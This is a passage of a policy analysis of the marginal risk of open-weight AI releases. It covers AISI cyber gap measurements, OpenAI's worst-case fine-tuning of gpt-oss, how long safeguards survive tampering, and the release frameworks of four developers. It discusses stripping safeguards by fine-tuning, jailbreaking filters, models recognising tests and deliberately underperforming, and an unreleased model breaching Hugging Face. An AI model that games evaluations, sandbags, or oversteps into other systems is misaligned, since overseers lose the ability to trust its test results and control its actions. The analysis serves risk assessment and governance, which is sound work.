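| Fake intimate images | Full | Partial | None | Partial | Partial | None |
| Child sexual abuse images | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |

Six of the seven analyses were incomplete, and four offered no evidence on marginal risk. The only complete analysis was a 2023 study of child sexual abuse images by Thiel and colleagues. As a baseline, they found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they studied. They traced most of the generated material to the open-weight Stable Diffusion models, explained why watermarks on those models fail, and described the extra burden on moderators and police, who have to identify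 real children among the generated images.

The scores support only limited conclusions. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't establish on its own that open weights increase the risk. It also can't establish that they don't. The studies date from 2019 to 2023, and some were not designed to compare open-weight models with anything.

Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of fake intimate images considerable, because people with no special skill can use a model fine-tuned to depict a particular person, on a laptop or phone, with no working guardrails. They judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the same models, and ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 both spotted the same memory error in a piece of code.

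That second rating is probably out of date. It was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had ever seen, according to its report *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Because Kapoor and colleagues stated their assumptions, readers can see that the rating needs to be redone.

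### "Others have already released something as capable"

A simple defence of a new release is that it adds little marginal risk because others have already released something as capable. This argument needs four premises.

1. A model at least as good at the harmful task is already available.
2. The people who would misuse the new model can use the existing one just as freely.
3. Withholding the new model would therefore prevent almost no harm.
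4. A release that adds almost no harm is acceptable.

Whether premise 1 is true depends on what "as good" covers. For an open-weight model, Tse and colleagues want assessors to count any capability a well-resourced group could add by fine-tuning, and two models with equal scores on release may differ once fine-tuned. Cost also matters. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. An attacker using DeepSeek V4-Pro therefore gets about 45 times as many attempts for the same money. This matters a lot for mass scanning of websites but hardly at all for a gang that expects a $5 million ransom.

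Premise 1 also gets easier to satisfy with every release, because each new model joins the baseline for the next. A model that would have looked alarming compared with the tools of 2021 can therefore look ordinary in 2026, though nobody decided that the higher level of risk was acceptable. Some developers guard against this drift by fixing the baseline. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, the biology threshold is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI kept that date in its later *Frontier Governance Framework*. For novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline.

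A fixed baseline also has a drawback. If a dangerous model has been downloadable for two years, comparing a new model with the tools available in 2021 shows how dangerous AI has become, but gives little indication of what withholding the new model would achieve. Assessors need both a fixed baseline, which is better for deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to need strong safeguards, and a current one, which is better for estimating the effect of a particular release.

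Premise 2 fails when the existing model is hosted. In the example of the thousand fraudsters, suppose the 15% model runs on its provider's servers and the provider has shut out half the fraudsters. If someone publishes the weights of the 16% model, the 500 who still had access gain one percentage point and the other 500 gain six. The marginal risk is 35 frauds instead of 10, although the two models' test scores have not changed. A release of weights should therefore be compared with the best model that attackers can already use without supervision.

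Defenders of open weights reply that users can get around hosted controls through jailbreaks and fine-tuning services. In cyber security, a provider also struggles to tell whether a request comes from someone fixing a flaw or someone who wants to exploit it. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want assessors to test a hosted model's safeguards before giving them credit. The reply is correct but limited. If the provider had shut out only 50 of the fraudsters, the marginal risk would be about 12 frauds, close to the original 10. Assessors would therefore need to measure how much premise 2 matters for a particular model, because a general survey such as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* can't supply that number.

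Premise 3 brings in what a developer loses by withholding a model. If a rival will publish an equivalent anyway, the developer gives up the benefits of release and prevents little harm. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, applies this to countries. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and he argues that an American withdrawal would leave the rest of the world using them. He thinks hosted American models couldn't replace open ones, because open models are often cheaper and companies like to modify them and keep their data in-house. He adds that the United States would have less credibility in negotiating safety standards for a kind of model it didn't make.

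Hedlin's argument is stronger against a national ban than in favour of any single release. It relies on American open-weight models being safer than the ones they replace, but he says that users can often remove a model's guardrails easily. He expects American researchers to develop lasting protections. Until they do, an equally capable American model would add to the dangerous models in circulation, or at best replace one with another.

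Withholding a model's weights can also be worthwhile when it only delays the harm. If public weights would cause $10 million more harm a month than a hosted version and a rival will publish similar weights in six months, waiting prevents $60 million of harm. It may prevent more, since defenders can spend those months finding and fixing flaws. If companies treat a rival's expected release as an existing one, two companies with similar unreleased models could each cite the other's plans, and both publish a model that neither would have published first.

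Premise 4 treats each release separately, but small additions to risk accumulate. If every developer follows a rule that its release may raise expected harm by no more than 10%, ten releases can still raise it to 2.6 times its original level. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend in capability should change the threshold for release. That helps a little, but no single developer is responsible for the total, which is an argument for having someone outside the companies track it. Benefits also accumulate across releases, and Kapoor and colleagues admit that their framework has no way of weighing them against marginal risk. A small added risk may be well worth accepting, but not if the model is no more useful than existing ones.

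### How far open-weight models trail

Premises 1 and 3 both depend on the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps. AISI measured this gap for cyber attacks in July 2026. It gave each model 70 narrow tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or breaking into a website, with five attempts at each. Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with technical training but little security experience, and eight usually require an expert with at least ten years of experience. AISI also ran the models through simulated networks, including the corporate attack that Mythos Preview had completed, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. For each open-weight model, it then looked for a closed model that had done about as well and counted the months between their releases.

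| Open-weight model | Lag on the narrow tasks | Lag on the corporate attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | 4 months (matches Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex) | Just under 7 months (matches Claude Opus 4.5) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months (matches Claude Opus 4.5) | More than 7 months (falls below Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

AISI's headline estimate is that open-weight models trail by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at the time, better than it fits DeepSeek's. The strongest model is the right one to use for marginal risk because an attacker can choose it. For general AI performance, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a gap of four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

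The cyber figure may slightly overstate the gap because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models. The simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI also tested fewer of these networks than narrow tasks, so it gives the longer lags less weight. It warns against applying any of the results to other fields, such as biology.

A lag in months also doesn't measure the gap in ability between models, because closed models don't improve at a steady rate. GLM-5.2 came out in June and matched models from February, but the big jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came in between. Adding four to seven months to April 2026 would put an open-weight model at their level between August and November. AISI says its results can't predict whether one will arrive by then. The obvious test is GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model.

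The gap gives a rough way to estimate the marginal risk of publishing weights. Releasing a new model no better than GLM-5.2 in July 2026 would have added little risk, at least if it cost about as much to run. Publishing the weights of a model at the level of Mythos Preview would have given attackers unsupervised use of it months early and left defenders with that much less time.

Tse and colleagues propose scaling a developer's checks in a similar way. A model that exceeds the best closed models would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that equals them would get standardised tests, and one well below them a simplified evaluation. Used alone, this approach would have the same drift problem, because a model could become steadily more dangerous and still qualify for the lightest checks as long as the closed models improved faster. Tse and colleagues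 largely avoid this by keeping fixed red lines that apply however far ahead the closed models are.

### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI added a marginal risk provision to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. If another leading developer releases a system with High or Critical dangerous capabilities (the framework's two capability thresholds) without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's, with information to back this up. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision when it appeared.

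The conditions require more than showing that others have done it, and the first addresses marginal risk directly. The last, that OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the rival's, is weak if the rival has published its model's weights. Anyone can remove the safeguards from such a model, so OpenAI could relax its own a long way and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk would then have to provide nearly all the protection, and OpenAI would judge whether it was met.

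Rivals' releases can also affect a decision less visibly. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, which assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, routinely considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". OpenAI attaches no special conditions to this, although it promises to publish its reasoning for major releases. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, does not mention rivals in its rules for accepting risk.

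The 2025 provision may not last. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), after one of its unreleased models breached Hugging Face's systems and another, Astra, neared the Critical threshold for cyber security. In September, OpenAI still used the framework to rate Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra*, and it does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. Its recent public statements lean against the provision. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI described pausing training and holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra until they met its own standards, and accepted that this slows its releases.

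Anthropic's policy also depends on what rivals do, but through a different mechanism. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its models' absolute risk to an acceptable level whatever anyone else did. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated the measures it will take regardless of competitors from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic considers this situation likely enough to prepare for but says it hasn't yet arisen. It also makes some commitments that take effect when it is confident that other relevant developers are following the industry-wide recommendations.

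So OpenAI's clause lets it do less when a rival does less. Anthropic instead promised to match competitors' safeguards where those are more effective and cost about the same, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre. The analysis also found that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. But Anthropic did drop its pledge to pause. One executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A critic wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company no longer rules out releasing a potentially unsafe model if someone else did so first.

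## Testing a model for the access level it will have

Comparing a new release with existing models requires test scores, and a model's score depends on which version the testers use. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, using gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released that August. One of the company's tests asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score roughly 20% on it. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI also trained a copy to comply and to get better at biology, and that copy beat the experts. A risk matrix needs both results, in different columns, because the zero applies to people who use the model as released, while the higher score applies to anyone who can alter it or download a copy that someone else has altered.

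| Access level | Version to test | What else to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal use only | The model without safeguards, if staff can use it that way | Security of the weights, and which systems the model can reach |
| Safety-filtered public access | The complete service, with filters and monitoring on | How far persistent users get before the provider stops them |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Copies altered through the service | Whether the provider notices harmful training data |
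| Trusted access | The model with the looser safeguards that approved users get | Identity checks and account security |
| Public weights | The most dangerous version a capable actor could make | Whether built-in safeguards survive further training |

Test results therefore don't carry over when a developer changes how it releases a model. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting after any material change in the release mode, and after changes to training, tools or architecture.

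### Testing a service and its gatekeepers

Testing a hosted model with its safeguards on is fair only if the testers are as persistent as a determined user. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point questioned 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and varied whether the user admitted to harmful intent, gave no reason or claimed to be a researcher. It took one answer per prompt and did not follow up after a refusal. The centre calls all its figures lower bounds because ordinary users start pushing back within minutes when a model refuses.

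The filter and the monitoring need testing together. Suppose, for example, that a filter stops 95% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent. A user who can try 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one request through. If the provider bans users after three attempts, the chance is 14%. A test of the filter alone would give 95% in both cases.

Testers should also find out what harmful capabilities the filters are blocking. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's hosted model o3 that had no refusal training, to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking the ordinary version. If the version without refusal training can do little harm, it matters less that a filter sometimes fails.

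For trusted access, the developer has to test the model as approved users receive it, and test how well its access controls keep everyone else out. Staff or contractors can apply with false credentials, and a security team can try to take over the accounts of partners who have agreed to the exercise. Neither test covers a properly verified user who turns out to have bad intentions, so the developer should also have a tester use an approved account suspiciously and measure how long the monitors take to notice.

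These checks need many trials. Anterola and colleagues' cyber calculation assumed that trusted access leaves only 0.5% of the exposure to criminals who target small firms. If identity checks had to achieve that alone, testers would need to see about 600 impostors in a row fail to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 200 get through. A programme with 40 members can investigate each member instead, but a programme meant for thousands of people can't.

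### What a capable actor could make of the weights

For models with public weights, Tse and colleagues ask assessors to consider a range of altered versions rather than one finished product. They describe four kinds of people who might alter the model: ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional engineering teams, and groups with resources close to the original developer's. A release reaches all four at once, so assessors rating the risk from a novice should assume that someone more skilled has already removed the safeguards and shared the result.

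Ordinary evaluation, in which testers type prompts and read the answers, gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Testers who can modify the weights get closer to its full abilities, and the difference can be large. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* compared dangerous abilities with safeguards intact and removed, in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The gap widened as the models grew, presumably because larger models contain more knowledge that refusals can hide. Testing only the released version is therefore likely to become more misleading as models improve.

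Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set lower capability thresholds for open-weight models. A capability that would be tolerable behind an API can become unacceptable once nobody controls who uses the model.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues studied how dangerous gpt-oss could become in the hands of a strong attacker. They assumed the attacker had machine learning expertise, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they trained a near-final copy of gpt-oss-120b with OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. They never released the models this training produced.

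They first made a version that almost never refused but kept its general abilities. For biology, they also trained the model with a web browser, collections of biology questions, and practice at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the skill in which it trailed human experts most. For cyber security, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, with a terminal and a browser, and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

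The main comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had already judged below its "High" threshold in both fields. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. The biology tests also included three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests.

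| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in protocols (ProtocolQA) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on creating a threat | Worse | Too close to separate |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
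| SecureBio's four tests, on average | Similar | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Five simulated networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

The one-point lead on tacit knowledge differs from the 1.2-point deficit Zhang reports, but both gaps are small enough to be noise, since some of the study's confidence intervals are several points wide. On ProtocolQA, the model scored below the strongest human experts, who got 54%, even after the extra training.

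The cyber training achieved very little. The original model had never refused the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early. Other methods added no more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. A group searching open-source code for flaws on its own computers could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed inside a company's network probably couldn't.

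### From test results to a release

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI used these results in its release decision. OpenAI asked whether attackers could fine-tune the model to the High threshold, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that they could not. OpenAI also asked whether releasing the model would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models, and found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most tests. Wallace and colleagues write that the findings contributed to the decision to release the model, and concede that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability.

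The comparison with other open-weight models was conservative in one respect, because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only gpt-oss and so probably underestimated what attackers could already get from the others. But the training data were small and patchy, the tools were basic, and most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task. All three weaknesses could have made gpt-oss look safer than it was.

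The threshold is harder to check than the scores. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before release under a non-disclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight as adopted and one as partly addressed. The partly addressed recommendation, which METR considered urgent, was to publish clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them.

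This matters because o3 was a close call. It had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so METR thought that test especially important to the rating. METR prompted two improvements. OpenAI fixed a version of the test that had overstated scores, and it added the protocol practice to the training after METR asked for data more like the test. But without the rating criteria, readers can't tell how many more points would have changed the decision.

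METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI also did not ask it to consider an actor with more resources than the one in the study, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes its own version. The result is best read as an estimate for an attacker with a budget in the millions in August 2025. The cyber half soon became dated. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by October 2026 GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits.

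### How rarely developers test for open weights

OpenAI's study was unusual. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed open-weight models for RAND, a non-profit research organisation, in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*. They argue that existing evaluation practices were mostly designed for closed models and overlook risks specific to open weights. They propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches, numbered PE1 to PE4, and checked which of them developers had followed for models released from 2025 to April 2026. Of 37 model families, one fulfilled all four and most fulfilled none.

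The count means that anyone filling in the public-weights column for most of these models has little suitable evidence. It doesn't show that the 36 families are dangerous, since many may be too weak for the missing tests to matter. The usual substitute is a refusal rate. Wallace and colleagues note that recent open-weight releases had estimated harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts, which describes only the version the developer published. A high refusal rate is useful evidence about a chatbot built on the unmodified model, but it is almost no evidence about what someone could do by modifying it.

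### How long built-in safeguards last

Researchers often measure how durable built-in safeguards are by the number of fine-tuning steps they withstand. Each step is one small adjustment to the weights, made after the model processes a batch of examples. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper, the lead author of *Open Technical Problems*, estimates that the best protections added after the main training withstand a few dozen hostile steps, perhaps a couple of hundred. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites outside testers who found that the best methods for making models forget dangerous material withstood several hundred. Even several hundred steps are a minor obstacle to the attacker OpenAI imagined.

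One problem is that many of these methods hide knowledge without removing it. Tse and colleagues report that this is true of "unlearning", which aims to make a trained model forget a subject. They add that a capable model can also learn the subject again from documents in its prompt.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data looked more promising. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, removed a large amount of hazardous biology material before training. Casper, who took part, says this made the model about ten times as resistant to tampering as adding protections later did. Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defences and report no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. This makes sense because fine-tuning can easily remove a refusal but has to teach missing knowledge from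 the beginning.

Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss by about half, yet the model did as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability without that cut. Halving the material may be too little. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* examined models trained on biological sequences rather than ordinary text and found that fine-tuning could quickly restore some of the excluded knowledge.

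*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026) is the most direct challenge to the gains reported in *Deep Ignorance*. Many different sets of weights can give exactly the same answers yet change at different speeds under further training. The paper used this to make an unfiltered model appear as resistant to tampering as a filtered one, with little compute and without removing any knowledge. It concludes that the gains in *Deep Ignorance* were an artefact of how the weights happened to represent the model, and that filtering may offer little or no resistance to tampering once testers allow for this.

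Even if that is right, filtering still helps against people who use the model unaltered, because the model has less knowledge at release. But the tenfold figure is no longer a good reason to lower a rating for public weights. It is safer to rate that cell as if the safety training had been removed, and to give credit for filtering only after several independent teams have tried to restore the missing ability.

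Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are taken into account. Tse and colleagues want developers to report wider uncertainty about it for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because nobody knows how long the safeguards will hold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise lists the real-world effectiveness of safeguards as a key gap in the evidence.

### Cost, skill and models that notice

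Worst-case testing is expensive. The attacker in OpenAI's study had a seven-figure computing budget, and few developers have a comparable training system with which to imitate such an attacker. Time is also short. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to decide when the EU's AI Act should require companies to bear such burdens. It calls a test "proportional" when its value justifies the burden, which differs from RAND's use of the word. Irregular, an AI security company whose chief executive co-wrote the paper, lists computing, development effort and disruption among the burdens in its summary, *Science Policy Forum Paper*, and says a test must at least provide meaningful information.

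By that standard, a full worst-case study makes little sense for a small model that trails dozens of others. It does make sense for one near the frontier, because a refusal rate is easier to measure but doesn't show what the model could do in the worst case. Shared tools can reduce the work, and both *The Safety Gap Toolkit* and *TamperBench* (2026), a system for stress-testing safeguards against tampering, are attempts to provide them.

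A more serious problem is that the results depend on the testers' skill. If testers make a model do something dangerous, they have shown that the danger is real, but if they fail, the model may be incapable or they may have missed something. *TamperBench* describes a crisis in the evaluation of tamper resistance, in which studies choose different attacks, assume different attackers and measure success differently, so a safeguard can look strong because its inventors did not attack it hard. Even testing a version of the model trained not to refuse may underestimate its abilities. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* found that some of these models still refuse, while others flatter the user or are hard to steer, and any of these behaviors could lower the score of a capable model.

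The AI researcher David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous, but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang, who quotes him, adds that Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, even after extensive testing. Showing that a model is safe is harder still when its weights are open, because attackers can keep trying for years with techniques that did not exist at release. Testers who report a reassuring result should therefore also report the date, the testing budget and the methods they tried.

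Models can also recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) looked for signs of this in the internal activity of models including gpt-oss, and found that these signs grew steadily with model size. The finding shows only that models recognise tests, which need not change their behaviour. But if a model refuses more strictly when a prompt looks like a test, the hosted column of the matrix will look safer than it is. If it performs worse on dangerous tasks when it recognises a test, every column will look safer than it is.

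Testers can make their tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) rebuilt its simulated working environment and asked models to tell the resulting transcripts from records of real use. On ordinary tasks most did worse than chance, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But when the scenario included an opportunity for sabotage, all the models judged the transcripts more test-like than real ones. Worst-case fine-tuning may be less affected by models recognizing tests because it rewards a model for succeeding at the task, but a developer that relies on a low score should still check for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming.

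## How developers turn risk ratings into release decisions

To turn test results into a release decision, a developer needs a tolerance line, meaning the highest risk it will accept, and a rule for what happens on each side of it. With a risk matrix, the simplest rule is to allow an access level if every rating in its column is at or below the line. Suppose a model's bioweapons risk is low for internal use, medium for public hosted access and high for downloadable weights, while its risk of biased output is low, high and medium for the same three levels. If the line is at medium, the developer can only use the model internally, because the bias risk is too high for hosted access and the bioweapons risk is too high for publishing the weights. Reducing the hosted model's bias risk to medium would allow public hosted access, but the developer still couldn't publish the weights.

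A developer can also set a different maximum acceptable rating for each risk. Suppose it accepts a medium risk of bias but only a low risk of bioweapons, and the bioweapons risk of hosted access is rated higher than that. Reducing bias won't make hosted access acceptable. The developer has to improve its filters until the bioweapons rating falls to low, or offer the model to a smaller group.

Anterola and colleagues estimate that the cyber harm from public weights is about 3.5 times the harm from filtered public access. Under a fixed limit on harm, the most harmful model a developer could publish would therefore have to be about 3.5 times less harmful than the most harmful one it could host with filters. The estimates depend on guesses about how well safeguards work, so the true ratio could be very different, but it is unlikely to be below 1.

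### Thresholds first, access second

Few developers publish a table like that. Most company policies set a capability threshold, call for tests of whether a model has reached it, and then require safeguards before the model goes any further. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, set the pattern by pairing capability levels with packages of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put the next package in place in time, as GovAI recounts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies, including xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. By METR's count, nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

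Developers' frameworks still contain a risk matrix, but readers have to reconstruct it. OpenAI, for example, has two capability thresholds. A model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at Critical could open unprecedented ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a Critical model also needs them during development. In a matrix with capability levels as rows and access levels as columns, High rules out public access until the safeguards are adequate, and Critical rules out internal access too.

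The table reconstructs the columns for four companies from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (July 2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm categories | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber attack, AI self-improvement; the 2026 framework adds harmful manipulation and loss of control | Known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attack, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Chemical and biological weapons, cyber attack, loss of control |
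| Thresholds | High and Critical; three tiers in the 2026 framework | One per category | Critical levels, plus lower "tracked" levels for weapons and misalignment | Moderate or lower, high, critical |
| Internal use | Safeguards during development at Critical | Monitoring, and logs of all critical AI development once AI greatly speeds up research | No extra safeguards for misuse; a review of high-risk internal uses for AI research and misalignment | Development stops at critical unless the risk is acceptable |
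| Trusted access | No separate threshold | Vetted users can get exemptions from filters | Google may skip the full assessment for a small group of trusted testers | Meta considers giving defenders access separately |
| Public hosted access | Safeguards must bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level | Filters, monitoring and rewards for people who report jailbreaks | Google must accept the remaining risk, with a written safety case at critical levels | Safeguards must reduce the risk to moderate |
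| Public weights | No separate threshold; OpenAI tested gpt-oss after hostile fine-tuning | Safeguards against theft of the weights | Google can waive its security level if it judges that benefits outweigh risks | Same line as hosted access, with tests that include fine-tuning |

The tiers in OpenAI (2026) largely correspond to the thresholds in the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI calls the foundation of its approach. Tier 2 for cyber attack and for weapons resembles High, and Tier 3 resembles Critical. Harmful manipulation has no tiers yet, because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release deals with it better than testing beforehand. That reasoning holds for a hosted model, but OpenAI can do little monitoring once the weights are public, so an open-weight release would leave harmful manipulation with neither a threshold nor its main safeguard.

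The *Frontier Governance Framework* lets OpenAI treat a model as having reached a threshold when it can't rule that out. For each release, OpenAI records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that judgment. Those changes should always include a move from hosted access to public weights.

### What the thresholds leave open

Misuse thresholds mostly don't restrict internal use. Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough to prevent its own staff from misusing a model. Its thresholds for AI research do apply to internal use, since a misaligned model could do damage without leaving the company. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, explained that Google was extending its safety reviews to large internal deployments for this reason.

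A cyber threshold did affect internal use of OpenAI's model Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet new security requirements, restricted the networks and tools the model could reach, and began monitoring everything it did as an agent, including during training. In September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the highest rating in its framework, yet by late 2026 anyone could use a later version with standard safeguards. A threshold determines what the safeguards have to achieve, and access then depends on whether the developer believes they achieve it.

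Google's policy is the most explicit about publishing weights. When a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google must meet two conditions before releasing it. Deployment safeguards must bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and the weights must have adequate security. Google can satisfy the second condition by judging that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks, but the first still applies. Since most deployment safeguards disappear once people can download a model, Google would have to argue that the risk is acceptable with hardly any safeguards, perhaps because equally capable models are already available. The first condition therefore limits the exception for published weights, provided Google applies it to the versions that users could make by altering them.

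Meta comes closest to an explicit matrix, because it rates a model for a particular kind of release. For internal use, Meta tests the basic model. For an app or API, it adds tools and supporting software. For public weights, or an API that allows fine-tuning, it also trains the model further to find out how dangerous it could become. The same model can therefore be rated moderate for one kind of release and high for another. Meta also plans to update its published safety report if it later releases the weights of a hosted model.

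Meta's own releases show why it needs separate columns. The first Muse Spark model came out in April 2026 without public weights. According to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, Meta still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2 but had not decided about the stronger version 1.3. Safety could explain the difference, but Meta could also want to keep its best model from competitors. The framework sets the maximum access allowed, and a company can choose to give less.

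In Meta's example pass marks for BioTIER, a test of refusals in biology, a model must refuse or safely answer at least 80% of ordinary prompts and 40% of prompts that use common jailbreaks. A model could therefore pass even if six in ten jailbreak attempts succeeded. That might be tolerable for a hosted model if monitors catch people who keep trying, and Meta may set higher marks for stronger models.

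### The same ability under four policies

Two companies can test equally capable models, follow their policies faithfully and still end up with different duties, as their thresholds for cyber attacks show. OpenAI's High threshold covers a model that can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. Google's covers a model that gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Because Google's threshold depends on expected harm as well as capability, Anterola and colleagues conclude that one model could reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google's. For instance, Google might reasonably decide that few criminals would use an ability that meets OpenAI's threshold.

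Anthropic's scaling policy has no cyber threshold. An earlier version listed cyber attacks as a possible danger but deferred setting a threshold, and version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026. Anthropic still tests for cyber ability, but the policy doesn't require it to act on the results. Separate documents address its legal duties, and its rules for users cover a wider range of harms than the policy does.

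Meta first tests a model on simple hacking puzzles and measures the chance that it solves each one at least once in ten attempts. If that chance is 75% or more in any category of puzzle, the model is provisionally high-risk, and Meta won't release it in that form until harder tests are complete. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on only 13% of single attempts would reach that threshold. To confirm the high rating for attacks on organisations, the model must, for example, break into a realistic corporate network without setting off any alarms from standard defences.

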